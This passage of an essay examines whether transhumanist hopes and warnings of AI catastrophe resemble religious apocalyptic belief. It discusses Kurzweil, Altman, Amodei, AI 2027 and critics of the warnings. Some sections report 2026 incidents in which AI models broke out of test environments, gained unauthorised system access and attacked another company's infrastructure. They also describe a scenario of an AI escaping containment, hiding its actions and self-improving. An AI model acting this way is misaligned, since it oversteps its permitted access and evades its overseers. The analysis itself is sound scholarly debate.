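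Kurzweil's vision also differs from ancient apocalyptic belief. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci himself says that most apocalyptic believers objected to the bodies of sinful humanity, not to bodies in general. Paul looked forward to a better body, while Kurzweil is willing to do without a physical one, which puts him closer to Plato on this point. The ancient authors also expected God to judge people and separate the righteous from the wicked. Kurzweil expects no judgement and excludes nobody for bad conduct, so his vision lacks one of the main consolations 1 Enoch offered its readers, the prospect that their oppressors will be punished.

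Geraci has strong evidence for his reading of these four books. Kurzweil himself called his work a "spiritual quest". Geraci's evidence is weaker for his claim that such beliefs have become ubiquitous in Western public discussion of robotics. *Rolling Stone* profiled Kurzweil in 2009, and advance tickets for a documentary about him sold out at the Tribeca Film Festival, but people can buy tickets out of curiosity, without sharing his beliefs. Geraci also reports that even within this group, the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

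### Did these hopes descend from Christianity?

Two sets of beliefs can resemble each other because one comes from the other, or because people facing the same problem, such as death, reached similar answers. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress comes from the Bible. He thought the ancient Greeks mostly saw history as a cycle, while the Bible gave it a direction and a goal, which modern philosophers kept after they had dropped God. Karl Marx is one of his main examples, with the working class as a chosen people who bring history to its fulfilment.

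In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), Eric Voegelin described modern revolutionary movements as a revival of Gnosticism, an ancient religious current whose followers sought release from an evil world through special knowledge. He accused these movements of trying to create heaven on earth. American conservatives turned his criticism into the slogan "Don't immanentize the eschaton!"

Michael Sherbert, who defended transhumanists against the charge of idolatry, nevertheless argues in his 2024 dissertation, *Transhumanism: A Religion without Religion*, that their movement carries on Christian ideology in scientific terms. He identifies four inherited structures: sacrifice, the sacredness of the human, the idea of humanity as godlike, and a messianic faith in a fixed future event, the singularity. He follows Jacques Derrida, who held that a secularised concept "remains religious". Derrida's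 example was sovereignty, which belonged first to God, then to kings by God's grace, and finally to the people.

No evidence could count against this claim, because if secularised concepts remain religious by definition, no change in transhumanism could make it secular. Sherbert accepts that democracy, tolerance and freedom have the same religious origins, so being "religious" in this sense doesn't distinguish transhumanists from their critics. He also thinks transhumanists are dangerously confident that technology will solve the problem of death. This practical warning is more useful, and it could be right whatever the origins of their ideas.

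The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg attacked Löwith's thesis in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that Christians expect God to break into history from outside, whereas progress comes from work that people are already doing, as when each generation of astronomers improves on the observations of the last. He also objected that talk of "secularisation" treats an idea like property seized from the Church. To prove the seizure, a historian would have to show that the idea originally belonged to the Church and that the later idea is the same one.

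Blumenberg had his own explanation of the resemblance, which he called reoccupation. Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. They kept asking after they lost confidence in the Christian answer, and modern thinkers stretched a fairly modest idea of progress until it seemed to answer the question. VoegelinView's *Modernity and Secularization Pt 1* stresses that Blumenberg's defence of modernity does not extend to this "religion of progress". Löwith still has supporters, including Tomasz Detlaf, whose *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique* rejects the charge that Löwith assumed a fixed religious substance beneath the changing words.

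Blumenberg distinguished progress from an intervention from outside, and the singularity can resemble either, depending on who describes it. Kurzweil predicts it by extending trends in computing, which is progress in Blumenberg's sense. Vernor Vinge described it as a break in history beyond which nobody can see, which is much more like an intervention from outside.

Krüger distinguishes transhumanism from what he calls technological posthumanism. He traces transhumanism to California in the 1960s, and especially to the futurist FM-2030, the psychedelic campaigner Timothy Leary and Robert Ettinger, who promoted cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Technological posthumanists have looked forward since the mid-1980s to AI replacing human beings. The main figures are Moravec, Kurzweil, Tipler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. They started from cybernetics, the study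 of control and information in machines and living things, and did not refer to the transhumanists before the early 2000s. According to Krüger, the idea of the singularity also draws on black-hole physics, the American frontier and older theories of accelerating progress.

Krüger does find religion among the sources, and historians can trace how it entered. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin taught that evolution was converging on an "Omega Point". Barrow and Tipler equated this with the final state of the universe, and Tipler identified it with God. Joseph Priestley and many other eighteenth-century British and American thinkers believed that progress was God's plan, so their belief in progress was not a secular replacement for Christianity.

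Documents that show who read whom are the most direct evidence that could help decide the matter. Moravec, for instance, took much from Arthur C. Clarke's science fiction, so a historian would have to ask where Clarke got his ideas.

Another way to test whether hopes of technological salvation descend from Christianity is to look at cultures that Christianity did less to shape, as Geraci does with Japan. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and in 1928 some Japanese offered prayers to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature. These religious responses to machines don't involve mind uploading or an end to history, which fits the view that those ideas come from Christianity. However, Geraci's examples mostly show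 how people receive robots, not what they expect from the future. The wish to escape death is certainly older than Christianity, since Gilgamesh sought eternal life.

The third kind of evidence is shared arbitrary details. Scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes rarely make the same odd mistake independently. The equivalent here would be shared features that a wish to live longer doesn't explain, such as an earthly paradise before the final one, or raising people who died long ago.

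By these standards, the case for descent is very strong for the devout Nikolai Fedorov and for Tipler, who openly drew on Teilhard. It is fairly strong for Kurzweil's idea of an awakening universe and weak for people who want drugs against ageing. Proving descent would not settle whether a forecast is correct, and neither does the label "quasi-religious".

### Altman, Amodei and the language of prophecy

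Emilio Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked for prophecy in two essays. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "The Intelligence Age", which has about a thousand words, on his website on 23 September 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace" that October, and Barkett counts about ten thousand words in it.

Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which studies how wording and omissions make a social arrangement seem natural. This meant reading each essay closely for its structure and then comparing the two. Barkett chose them because they belong to the same genre, appeared within weeks of each other and came from competitors with good reasons to sound different. Barkett reasons that if the essays still use the same devices, the writers' personalities can't fully explain this, and the position of their companies probably matters too.

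Barkett found four shared moves:

- Self-exemption: the author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous promises. Amodei does this at length, Altman in a sentence conceding that the story won't be entirely positive.
- Teleological naturalization: the author presents advanced AI as the next step in history, not as the result of decisions by particular firms and investors. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Amodei thinks humanity was already heading towards democracy and that AI can get it there sooner.
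- Qualified acknowledgment: the author admits a risk and at once absorbs it into the optimistic story. Altman grants that jobs will change, and then observes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- Implicit indispensability: the author hardly mentions his company, but describes a future that people can't reach without companies like it. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the firm.

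Amodei anticipated the accusation near the start of his essay, where he says he is put off by people who talk about the future after powerful AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation" and calls it dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. He then predicts the defeat of most infectious diseases, the end of most cancer, a doubling of the human lifespan and perhaps an "eternal 1991", in which democracy prevails permanently. Barkett concludes that Amodei correctly identified prophetic grandiosity and then practised it himself. On this reading, Amodei isn't acting in bad faith, because leaders in his position feel a strong pull towards such visions.

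That verdict is too hard on Amodei. Barkett distinguishes self-exemption from ordinary caution by whether the caution narrows the claims that follow. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of physical experiments and the shortage of data. Partly because of these limits, his main forecast is 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, although he is open to much more. Barkett admits that this is a real attempt to set bounds. The forecast's size alone also doesn't make it a prophecy. Amodei gives reasons that a biologist can dispute and doesn't ask readers to trust a revelation.

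Together, the two essays promise relief from most disease and much poverty, which goes well beyond ordinary optimism. But they lack the features that make Moravec and Kurzweil so closely resemble ancient apocalyptic writers. Amodei imagines people living twice as long, but they still die and remain in their bodies, and he expressly avoids discussing uploaded minds.

Barkett acknowledges that the study can't show how readers responded, and that the two company heads may have converged because they imitated each other or faced the same market. The study also has no negative case, because no other firm is in quite the same position. Barkett proposes looking at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next, but companies outside AI would be an even better comparison. If the heads of drug and energy firms make the same four moves, then the moves have little to do with AI or salvation and are typical of chief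 executives who write about the future.

### Becker's attack, and a reply

The science journalist Adam Becker rejects the whole vision as an ideology of technological salvation in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He objects that it reduces every problem to a technological one, that it suits the technology industry's need for endless growth, and that it offers transcendence, an escape from all limits, including death. Henry Farrell's sympathetic review, *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026), compares the believers to the alchemists at the court of Emperor Rudolf II, who wasted his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone. Becker responds to the dream of an "immortal future in space" by arguing that people have to accept physical limits before they can see the political choices open to them.

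Farrell mentions that the book contains little about AI as a working technology, such as its use in simulating how proteins fold. A transhumanist could build on this point to argue that transhumanist hopes belong with medicine and not with religion, because living people can check what transhumanists promise but cannot check a promise of heaven. Doctors can test a promised cure, for example, by giving it to some patients and not to others.

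Geraci, who has pressed the religious comparison more than most, accepts in *Engineering Prophecies* that technological progress is measurable and that a forecast based on it is, on the face of it, more promising than a night-time vision. But he doubts that exponential growth can last, and he thinks the leap from email suggestions to godlike machines is far bigger than its proponents admit. He also wrote in 2018 that Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. Progress in AI has since made that judgement out of date for machine intelligence, though not for uploading.

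The transhumanist reply is weak because it treats all transhumanist promises as being like the cure and all religious ones as being like heaven. Some religious promises can be tested. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, a religious community that began in Bedford, England, in 1919. Its members mailed out squares of linen carrying the "divine breath" of their leader, Mabel Barltrop. Anyone could test the linen by putting it in tap water and drinking the water as a cure for any illness. Thousands of people did so and reported back, and their reports survive in an archive. Some transhumanist promises, however, can't be tested by the people they are made to. Customers who pay for cryonics will never know if it fails, and no reader of Moravec or Tipler will live to see whether the universe becomes a single thinking computer.

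Testability therefore separates one promise from another more reliably than it separates transhumanists from believers. The promise of an anti-ageing drug is easy to test, while Kurzweil's forecasts are only partly testable. Krüger notes that in 1990 Kurzweil expected a conscious computer between 2020 and 2070, that in 1999 he expected humans and machines to have merged by 2099, and that in 2005 he brought the great change forward to 2045. People can check a forecast against its date, but he defined the singularity only as a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Unless he says in advance what would show that it hadn't happened, people in 2045 could still disagree about whether he was right.

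## Whether warnings of AI catastrophe are a doomsday belief

Critics compare both the hopes and the fears about AI to religion. The comparison matters more for the fears, because the people who warn that AI could kill everyone want governments to act. If they are only retelling an old story about the end of the world in technical language, governments could reasonably disregard their warnings.

Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) comes close to that conclusion. The essay, which the Social Science Research Council published in February, is about millenarianism, the belief that a great upheaval will bring a perfect age. Thelot finds the same six stages in most millenarian stories and in what people say about AI.

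| Stage | End-time stories | Stories about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt and people are discontented | Bodies are imperfect, and heredity is supposedly lowering intelligence |
| Prophecy | Someone foretells a cataclysm and urges listeners to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war and collapse leave only the worthy | People lose their jobs and AI agents upend society |
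| Existential risk | Good and evil meet, and humanity may not survive | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves or judges the world | A researcher solves the alignment problem |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on earth | Abundance, life on other planets and digital immortality |

Thelot adds closer parallels with the Book of Revelation. The superintelligence plays the Antichrist, because it deceives people by pretending to be good while it has other goals. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, and considers the AI apocalypse no different. On this view, the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

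Eliezer Yudkowsky's career makes the comparison stronger than Thelot does. When his early hopes for the singularity turned to fear, he kept the machine and its godlike powers and changed the ending. With that added to the textual parallels that Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil, the argument looks like this:

1. Warnings of AI catastrophe have the form of an apocalypse.
2. The apocalypses that people announced in the past did not come.
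3. So warnings of AI catastrophe deserve little weight.

### Do the warnings have this form?

Thelot's six stages fit AI only if one combines the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. The flawed body, the release from it and the digital paradise come from optimists such as Moravec and Kurzweil, while the extinction comes mostly from people who oppose the optimists' work. Thelot acknowledges that optimists are building the technology, but treats the hopes and the fears as one script. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants governments to forbid it, may believe in only two or three of the stages.

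Warnings of AI catastrophe also differ from Revelation in the role they give the disaster. In Revelation, the disasters have to happen before the new heaven and the new earth can come, so a believer can look forward to them. Thelot thinks the AI story works in the same way and calls its cataclysm "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise. But Yudkowsky thinks the catastrophe would destroy any chance of a good future, and that people can avoid it by not building the machine. He also doesn't expect a faithful remnant to survive. Thelot's discussion of who gets to be saved is about who could afford to upload their minds, which is a fair objection to the hopes for paradise but has little to do with the warnings.

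Some warnings barely resemble an apocalypse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) examines scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over more and more work and decisions until people have lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state. There is no final battle or rescue in these scenarios, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Jedlička thinks they are unlikely to unfold as described, because in them society slides towards disaster without much organised resistance. This objection doesn't depend on religion, and researchers can check it against how societies have responded to earlier technologies.

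The claim about form is therefore true of some famous warnings, in part, and false of others.

### The record of failed prophecies

The failure of past doomsday predictions is weaker evidence against new ones than it seems, because only survivors can compile a list of such predictions. If a prediction of total extinction had ever come true, nobody would have been left to record it, so the list would contain only failures however dangerous the past had been.

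Prophets of smaller disasters have sometimes been right. Thelot's earliest example is Simon bar Giora, a leader of the first-century Jewish revolt against Rome, whom some people saw as a possible messiah because of his victories. The historian Josephus, who lived through the same war, describes a peasant named Jesus son of Ananias, who went around Jerusalem for seven years crying woe to the city. The Roman governor decided he was mad, and a stone from a Roman siege engine later killed him. His warning was as religious as any of Thelot's examples, but it came true when the Romans destroyed Jerusalem in 70 CE.

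### Which warnings belong together?

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and intellectuals signed a manifesto against nuclear war. It describes a world in peril, calls on people to change, and ends with a choice between "a new Paradise" and "universal death". The manifesto fits Thelot's scheme at least as well as most writing about AI does, yet few people would conclude that governments should have ignored it. The war has not happened, but the Cuban missile crisis showed seven years later that the danger was real.

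Specialists who warn about technology have a mixed record. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and he was badly wrong. In the mid-1970s molecular biologists paused some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, and the accidents they feared never happened.

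The argument's result depends on what warnings of AI catastrophe are compared with. Dated religious prophecies of the end have never come true. Specialists' warnings about technology have come true much more often, though there is no agreed list from which to calculate a rate. Thelot compares AI warnings with the prophecies because they share a story, but a true warning would tend to have the same story. Anyone who warns of an avoidable disaster has to say what is wrong now, what will happen if nothing changes, who could prevent it, and usually how much better things could be.

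The apocalyptic form of a warning proves little about whether it is true, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a warning has a 10% chance of being true before its form is considered, and that 90% of false warnings and 60% of true ones have the apocalyptic form. Learning that this warning has the form then reduces its chance of being true from 10% to about 7%. If the form were equally common among true and false warnings, the chance would stay at 10%.

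A 7% chance of human extinction would still be one of the gravest problems any government had. But high stakes alone can't settle the matter, because anybody can threaten an infinite punishment, and a government that multiplied each threat's probability by its size would have to obey whichever prophet made the most extravagant threat. People who warn about AI therefore need evidence about AI. Thelot summarises Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goal might consume the Earth's resources, people included, but doesn't identify a step in it that fails.

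The origin of a fear or a hope does not show whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had a beginning, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The theory did resemble Genesis, but the resemblance turned out to be no help in judging whether the physics was right.

### A weaker argument that survives

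Motives still matter when outsiders have to decide whom to trust. A person who feels called to save humanity has a reason to want the danger to be real, and may notice evidence for it more readily than evidence against it. Other people therefore have grounds to discount that person's unsupported claims, but not their arguments. For the same reason, believers should say in advance what outsiders will be able to observe before the catastrophe, and should publicly change their minds if outsiders don't observe it.

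The same obligation applies to anyone else with a strong motive, including an investor who says that AI is safe.

Critics often doubt that believers in doomsday will give up their belief when a prediction fails, and they cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. The three had observed a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. She expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and believed flying saucers would rescue the faithful. According to the book, when neither arrived, the members kept their beliefs and started looking for converts.

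Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) used newly unsealed papers and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the book. Martin's group had been looking for converts well before the predicted date. Afterwards the group soon broke up, and Martin took back her prophecy. The researchers had also interfered with the group they were observing, and one of them, Henry Riecken, had posed as a spiritual authority. One small group that behaved quite differently from the published account can't support a general law that failure strengthens belief.

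Some movements outlast a failed prophecy. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When this did not happen, some of them decided that the date marked an event in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group. Many others gave up. How people respond to a failed prediction has to be examined case by case, and the people who warn about AI have left enough of a record to do so.

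### Two forecasts of 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, almost month by month, a scenario in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers early in 2027 and speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows around the end of the year. In one of its two endings, the AI exterminates humanity around 2030, and in the other, the leading company slows down and people stay in control.

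AI 2027 is unusually easy to test because it makes dozens of claims about the years before anything terrible happens. In early 2026 the forecasters checked their claims about 2025 and found that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at roughly two thirds of the predicted speed. By then they had also published a new model, which put the full automation of programming about three years later than their old one had. In the spring of 2026 they concluded that progress had picked up, and Kokotajlo moved his own estimate more than a year earlier again.

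Disappointed prophets also postpone the end, so the forecasters' delay proves little. But the forecasters also graded themselves, explained their changes and moved the date both earlier and later, which counts in their favour. Their hardest test is still ahead, because even the revised forecasts will look poor if AI systems are not doing the work of the best programmers by the end of the decade.

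Forecasts like these are also hard to score because they can change what happens. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, two companies that each expect the other to build superintelligence may race towards it. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If governments take *AI 2027* seriously and slow down AI research, the scenario will turn out to be wrong, even if it described well where things were heading. Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying what they expect under each policy, as Kokotajlo's team partly did with its two endings.

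Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do less well on this test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone, and calls for an international agreement to prevent this. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when it would happen. Their claim is conditional but clear, like "anyone who drinks this will die." The decisive test would be to build such a system, which nobody should do. Readers can only check the earlier steps of the argument, such as the claim that developers grow AI systems through training without fully understanding them, and that the systems therefore acquire aims that nobody intended. Evidence for those steps would make the danger more believable, but it would not come close to justifying the certainty of the title.

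### El Louadi's critique and the events of 2026

El Louadi (2025) criticizes the argument step by step in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He finds the same chain of reasoning in *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares: AI systems begin to improve themselves, this leads to superintelligence, and the superintelligence has lethal goals. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed any of these steps in the sixty years since I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion. According to him, human researchers had thought of every major advance in the design of AI models, and performance had improved smoothly as developers used more computing power, with no sudden upturn.

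This is a much better kind of objection than Thelot's because it concerns AI, but some of it is weaker than it sounds. For most of those sixty years no machine could do any AI research, so the absence of an explosion is little evidence of what would happen once machines could. El Louadi also points out that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, whether or not their abilities are still growing quickly. He also unfairly describes *AI 2027* as asserting near-certain doom, when humanity survives in one of its two endings.

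The record has changed since he wrote. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring. The unsanctioned actions included a cyberattack on the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

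These incidents support one step of the warnings, that capable systems can pursue a task in ways their developers did not want and can get past the barriers around them. They don't show a system with the goal of harming people, and no one has yet observed sustained self-improvement without human direction, the step El Louadi most doubts. If models take over more of AI research and progress does not speed up, his case will be much stronger than it was in 2025.

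In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the incidents to a narrow and badly designed class of agents. Their developers gave them hacking tools, removed the model's usual refusals, put few limits on their actions and left them running for long periods without supervision. Ordinary coding agents work differently, and he reports that OpenAI searched tens of millions of records of their activity without finding one serious incident. If he is right, companies could avoid most of the danger by not building such agents. Someone who fears superintelligence could answer that commercial pressure will push companies to build agents with this same combination of skill and independence. The incidents fit both accounts, so they should make a neutral observer only modestly more inclined to believe the warnings.

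### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and published seven posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about 6 million.

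Unusually, people still at Anthropic agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also published a plan to keep building.

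Some sceptics see such statements as advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left the company two months before his shares would have vested. This is good evidence that he believes his warning, but not that the warning is correct, since Miller's followers were also sincere and were wrong.

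Other critics complained that Coxon had offered nothing to check. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) points out that he named no dangerous project and published no emails or examples of managers ignoring warnings. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini still sees some value in the posts, because they may make it easier for other researchers to speak. Stanciuc describes Coxon's argument as more specific than the headlines suggested. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake, and said that private firms should not make such decisions alone.

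Newport gives a religious explanation, borrowing Adam Becker's phrase about an ideology of technological salvation. He guesses that people at these companies want to summon a "digital deity" that will "either heal the world or destroy it". He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could give up their most dangerous agents with almost no loss of revenue, so money can't be the reason they keep them. This is doubtful, because customers pay for agents that can work for a long time without help, and the two companies are competing with each other while both prepare to sell shares to the public. Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter calling for tools to slow down the automation of AI research, which people longing for a messianic age would be unlikely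 to request.

Newport and Thelot make similar diagnoses but draw opposite conclusions about policy. Thelot thinks the religious pattern makes the warnings less important for policy. Newport does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent, but he thinks a company driven by this ideology is dangerous anyway, and he suggests that Congress should step in.

The number of views doesn't help to decide between these readings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg also thinks the timing was good, because public opinion had already turned against data centres.

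Hubinger's estimate, a little above 10% over the next ten years, is a personal judgement, not a measured frequency. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Those questions set no deadline, so Hubinger is considerably more worried than the typical respondent was. If humanity is still here in 2036, this will hardly count against him, because he thought survival much more likely. His remark that Anthropic has no plan is more useful to outsiders, because Anthropic can publish a plan and other researchers can then judge whether it would work.

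### What people argue about when they argue about extinction

If the warnings were mainly a matter of faith, one might expect the two sides to clash over values or over whether the subject is religious. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026; first appeared December 2025) looked for the actual points of conflict in nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series that often deals with AI. The episodes ran from April 2018 to March 2026.

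In their method, two language models independently read a summary of what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and list the guest's conclusions and premises, including unspoken premises. A third model compares the two lists and produces a final one. The models then pair optimistic with pessimistic arguments, find pairs of premises that can't both be true, and mark a disagreement as a "root" if it doesn't depend on another one. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

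The corpus contains 209 conclusions about extinction and similar risks, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The table shows how often each kind of premise occurs in the opposing arguments and how often it is the root of a disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
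| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements are about cause and effect and what will happen. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards, and about whether humanity could recover from a serious failure.

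Koçak and colleagues sorted the optimists' causal arguments about extinction into 38 types. One type is the claim that talk of AI doom resembles a new religion, and only one speaker made it, in a single argument. By comparison, ten speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

The catalogue probably understates how common the comparison with religion is, because it groups arguments by their causal mechanism and doesn't count every mention of religion. Fridman's guests are also mostly scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, who may prefer technical objections or may be too polite to call an opponent a believer. A sample of theologians and cultural critics would surely look different. But among people who discuss AI risk at length with a technically trained host, arguments rarely depend on the comparison.

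Marc Andreessen said on Fridman's podcast in 2023 that claims about AI destroying humanity make no testable predictions and are therefore religious speculation, not science. He was right to ask for predictions, but wrong that there were none to check. Yudkowsky had described a fairly concrete sequence on the same podcast a few months earlier, in which a capable system finds security flaws, escapes the environment where its developers keep it, hides what it has done, and improves itself elsewhere until it can kill everyone. The incidents of 2026 resemble only the beginning of that sequence.

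## Seeing human beings as systems with flaws

Besides comparing these hopes and fears to religion, critics say that people who expect so much from machines have begun to see human beings as flawed machines. The transhumanist philosopher Max More gave them a clear example in 1999 with an open letter to Mother Nature. He thanked her for making human beings, called the result "glorious, yet deeply flawed", and announced seven amendments to the human constitution, starting with an end to ageing and death.

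In the flawed-system view, a human being is a mechanism whose limits are defects to be corrected. More's letter is partly a joke, and few people hold the view as a worked-out doctrine. It is more often an unspoken assumption, so critics can easily attribute it to people who don't hold it. A person can also hold it without feeling what the philosopher Günther Anders called Promethean shame, the embarrassment of being less perfect than the things we make.

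### Error, sin and illness

Everybody accepts that people make mistakes. In a study of eight hospitals published in 2009, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when the hospitals introduced a short safety checklist. The checklist makes up for a surgeon's forgetfulness without changing the surgeon's memory. Using it means admitting to being forgetful, but it doesn't commit the surgeon to any theory of what a person is.

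The Christian teaching that everyone is a sinner differs from the flawed-system view, although it sounds closer to it. People have to answer for a sin, to God or to a neighbour, and the remedy is repentance and forgiveness. A limit such as a poor memory is not a sin, or even a fault in itself, since in Genesis God calls the finite creatures he has made very good before any of them has sinned. Augustine's doctrine of original sin comes nearer to the flawed-system view because he thought that everyone is born damaged, but he located the damage in the will, which engineers could not repair.

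Doctors also treat the body as a mechanism with faults. On the philosopher Christopher Boorse's influential account, a disease makes some part of the body work less well than is typical for people of the same age and sex. A surgeon who repairs a heart valve wants it to work like other people's valves. In the flawed-system view, the standard is the best possible performance, so even a perfectly healthy person is defective. The line between treatment and enhancement is blurred. Almost everyone over fifty needs reading glasses, so a strict follower of Boorse might have to call them an enhancement.

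### The argument in four steps

The flawed-system view can take the form of an argument:

1. A person is a mechanism whose parts perform functions, such as seeing, remembering and deciding.
2. Observers can measure how well each function works against an optimum.
3. Any shortfall from the optimum is a defect.
4. Engineers should remove the defects.

Many neuroscientists accept that a person is a mechanism without concluding that people are defective. Calling a mechanism defective requires a standard for how it should work. The designer of a thermostat decides what temperature it should keep, but if nobody designed human beings, the standard has to come from somewhere else, and the possible standards conflict. Forgetting is a loss of data if memory is judged like a hard disk, but it can be a relief to someone getting over a bereavement. Natural selection favoured whatever kind of memory led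 to the most descendants, which may not have been the best kind for either storing data or easing grief. If each person sets the standard, as many transhumanists would prefer, people will disagree about which traits are defects.

Even if a human flaw is real, it doesn't follow that engineers should change the person. During the Second World War, pilots of American B-17 bombers kept retracting the landing gear on the runway when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat side by side. He attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control, and the mistakes stopped.

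### Cybernetics and research on bias

The idea of a person as a control system draws heavily on cybernetics. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow described purposeful action as correction through feedback, in which a system compares its position with its goal and reduces the difference. Wiener had been working on aiming anti-aircraft guns, and he thought the same mathematics could describe a hand reaching for a glass. The three compared the tremor of patients with a damaged cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, to a feedback loop that overcorrects and swings back and forth.

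Wiener later wrote that people are "not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves", and he speculated about sending a person by telegraph. But his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) is largely a protest against factories and armies that use people as components. He gave a way to measure how far a system is from its goal, but did not claim that human beings have a single goal or that they are bad at reaching it.

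From the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared people's judgements with something more like an optimum, the rules of logic and probability. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes one of their best-known experiments, about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. When Tversky and Kahneman said that a programme would save 200 of them, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it. The options were the same, so the wording must have swayed many participants.

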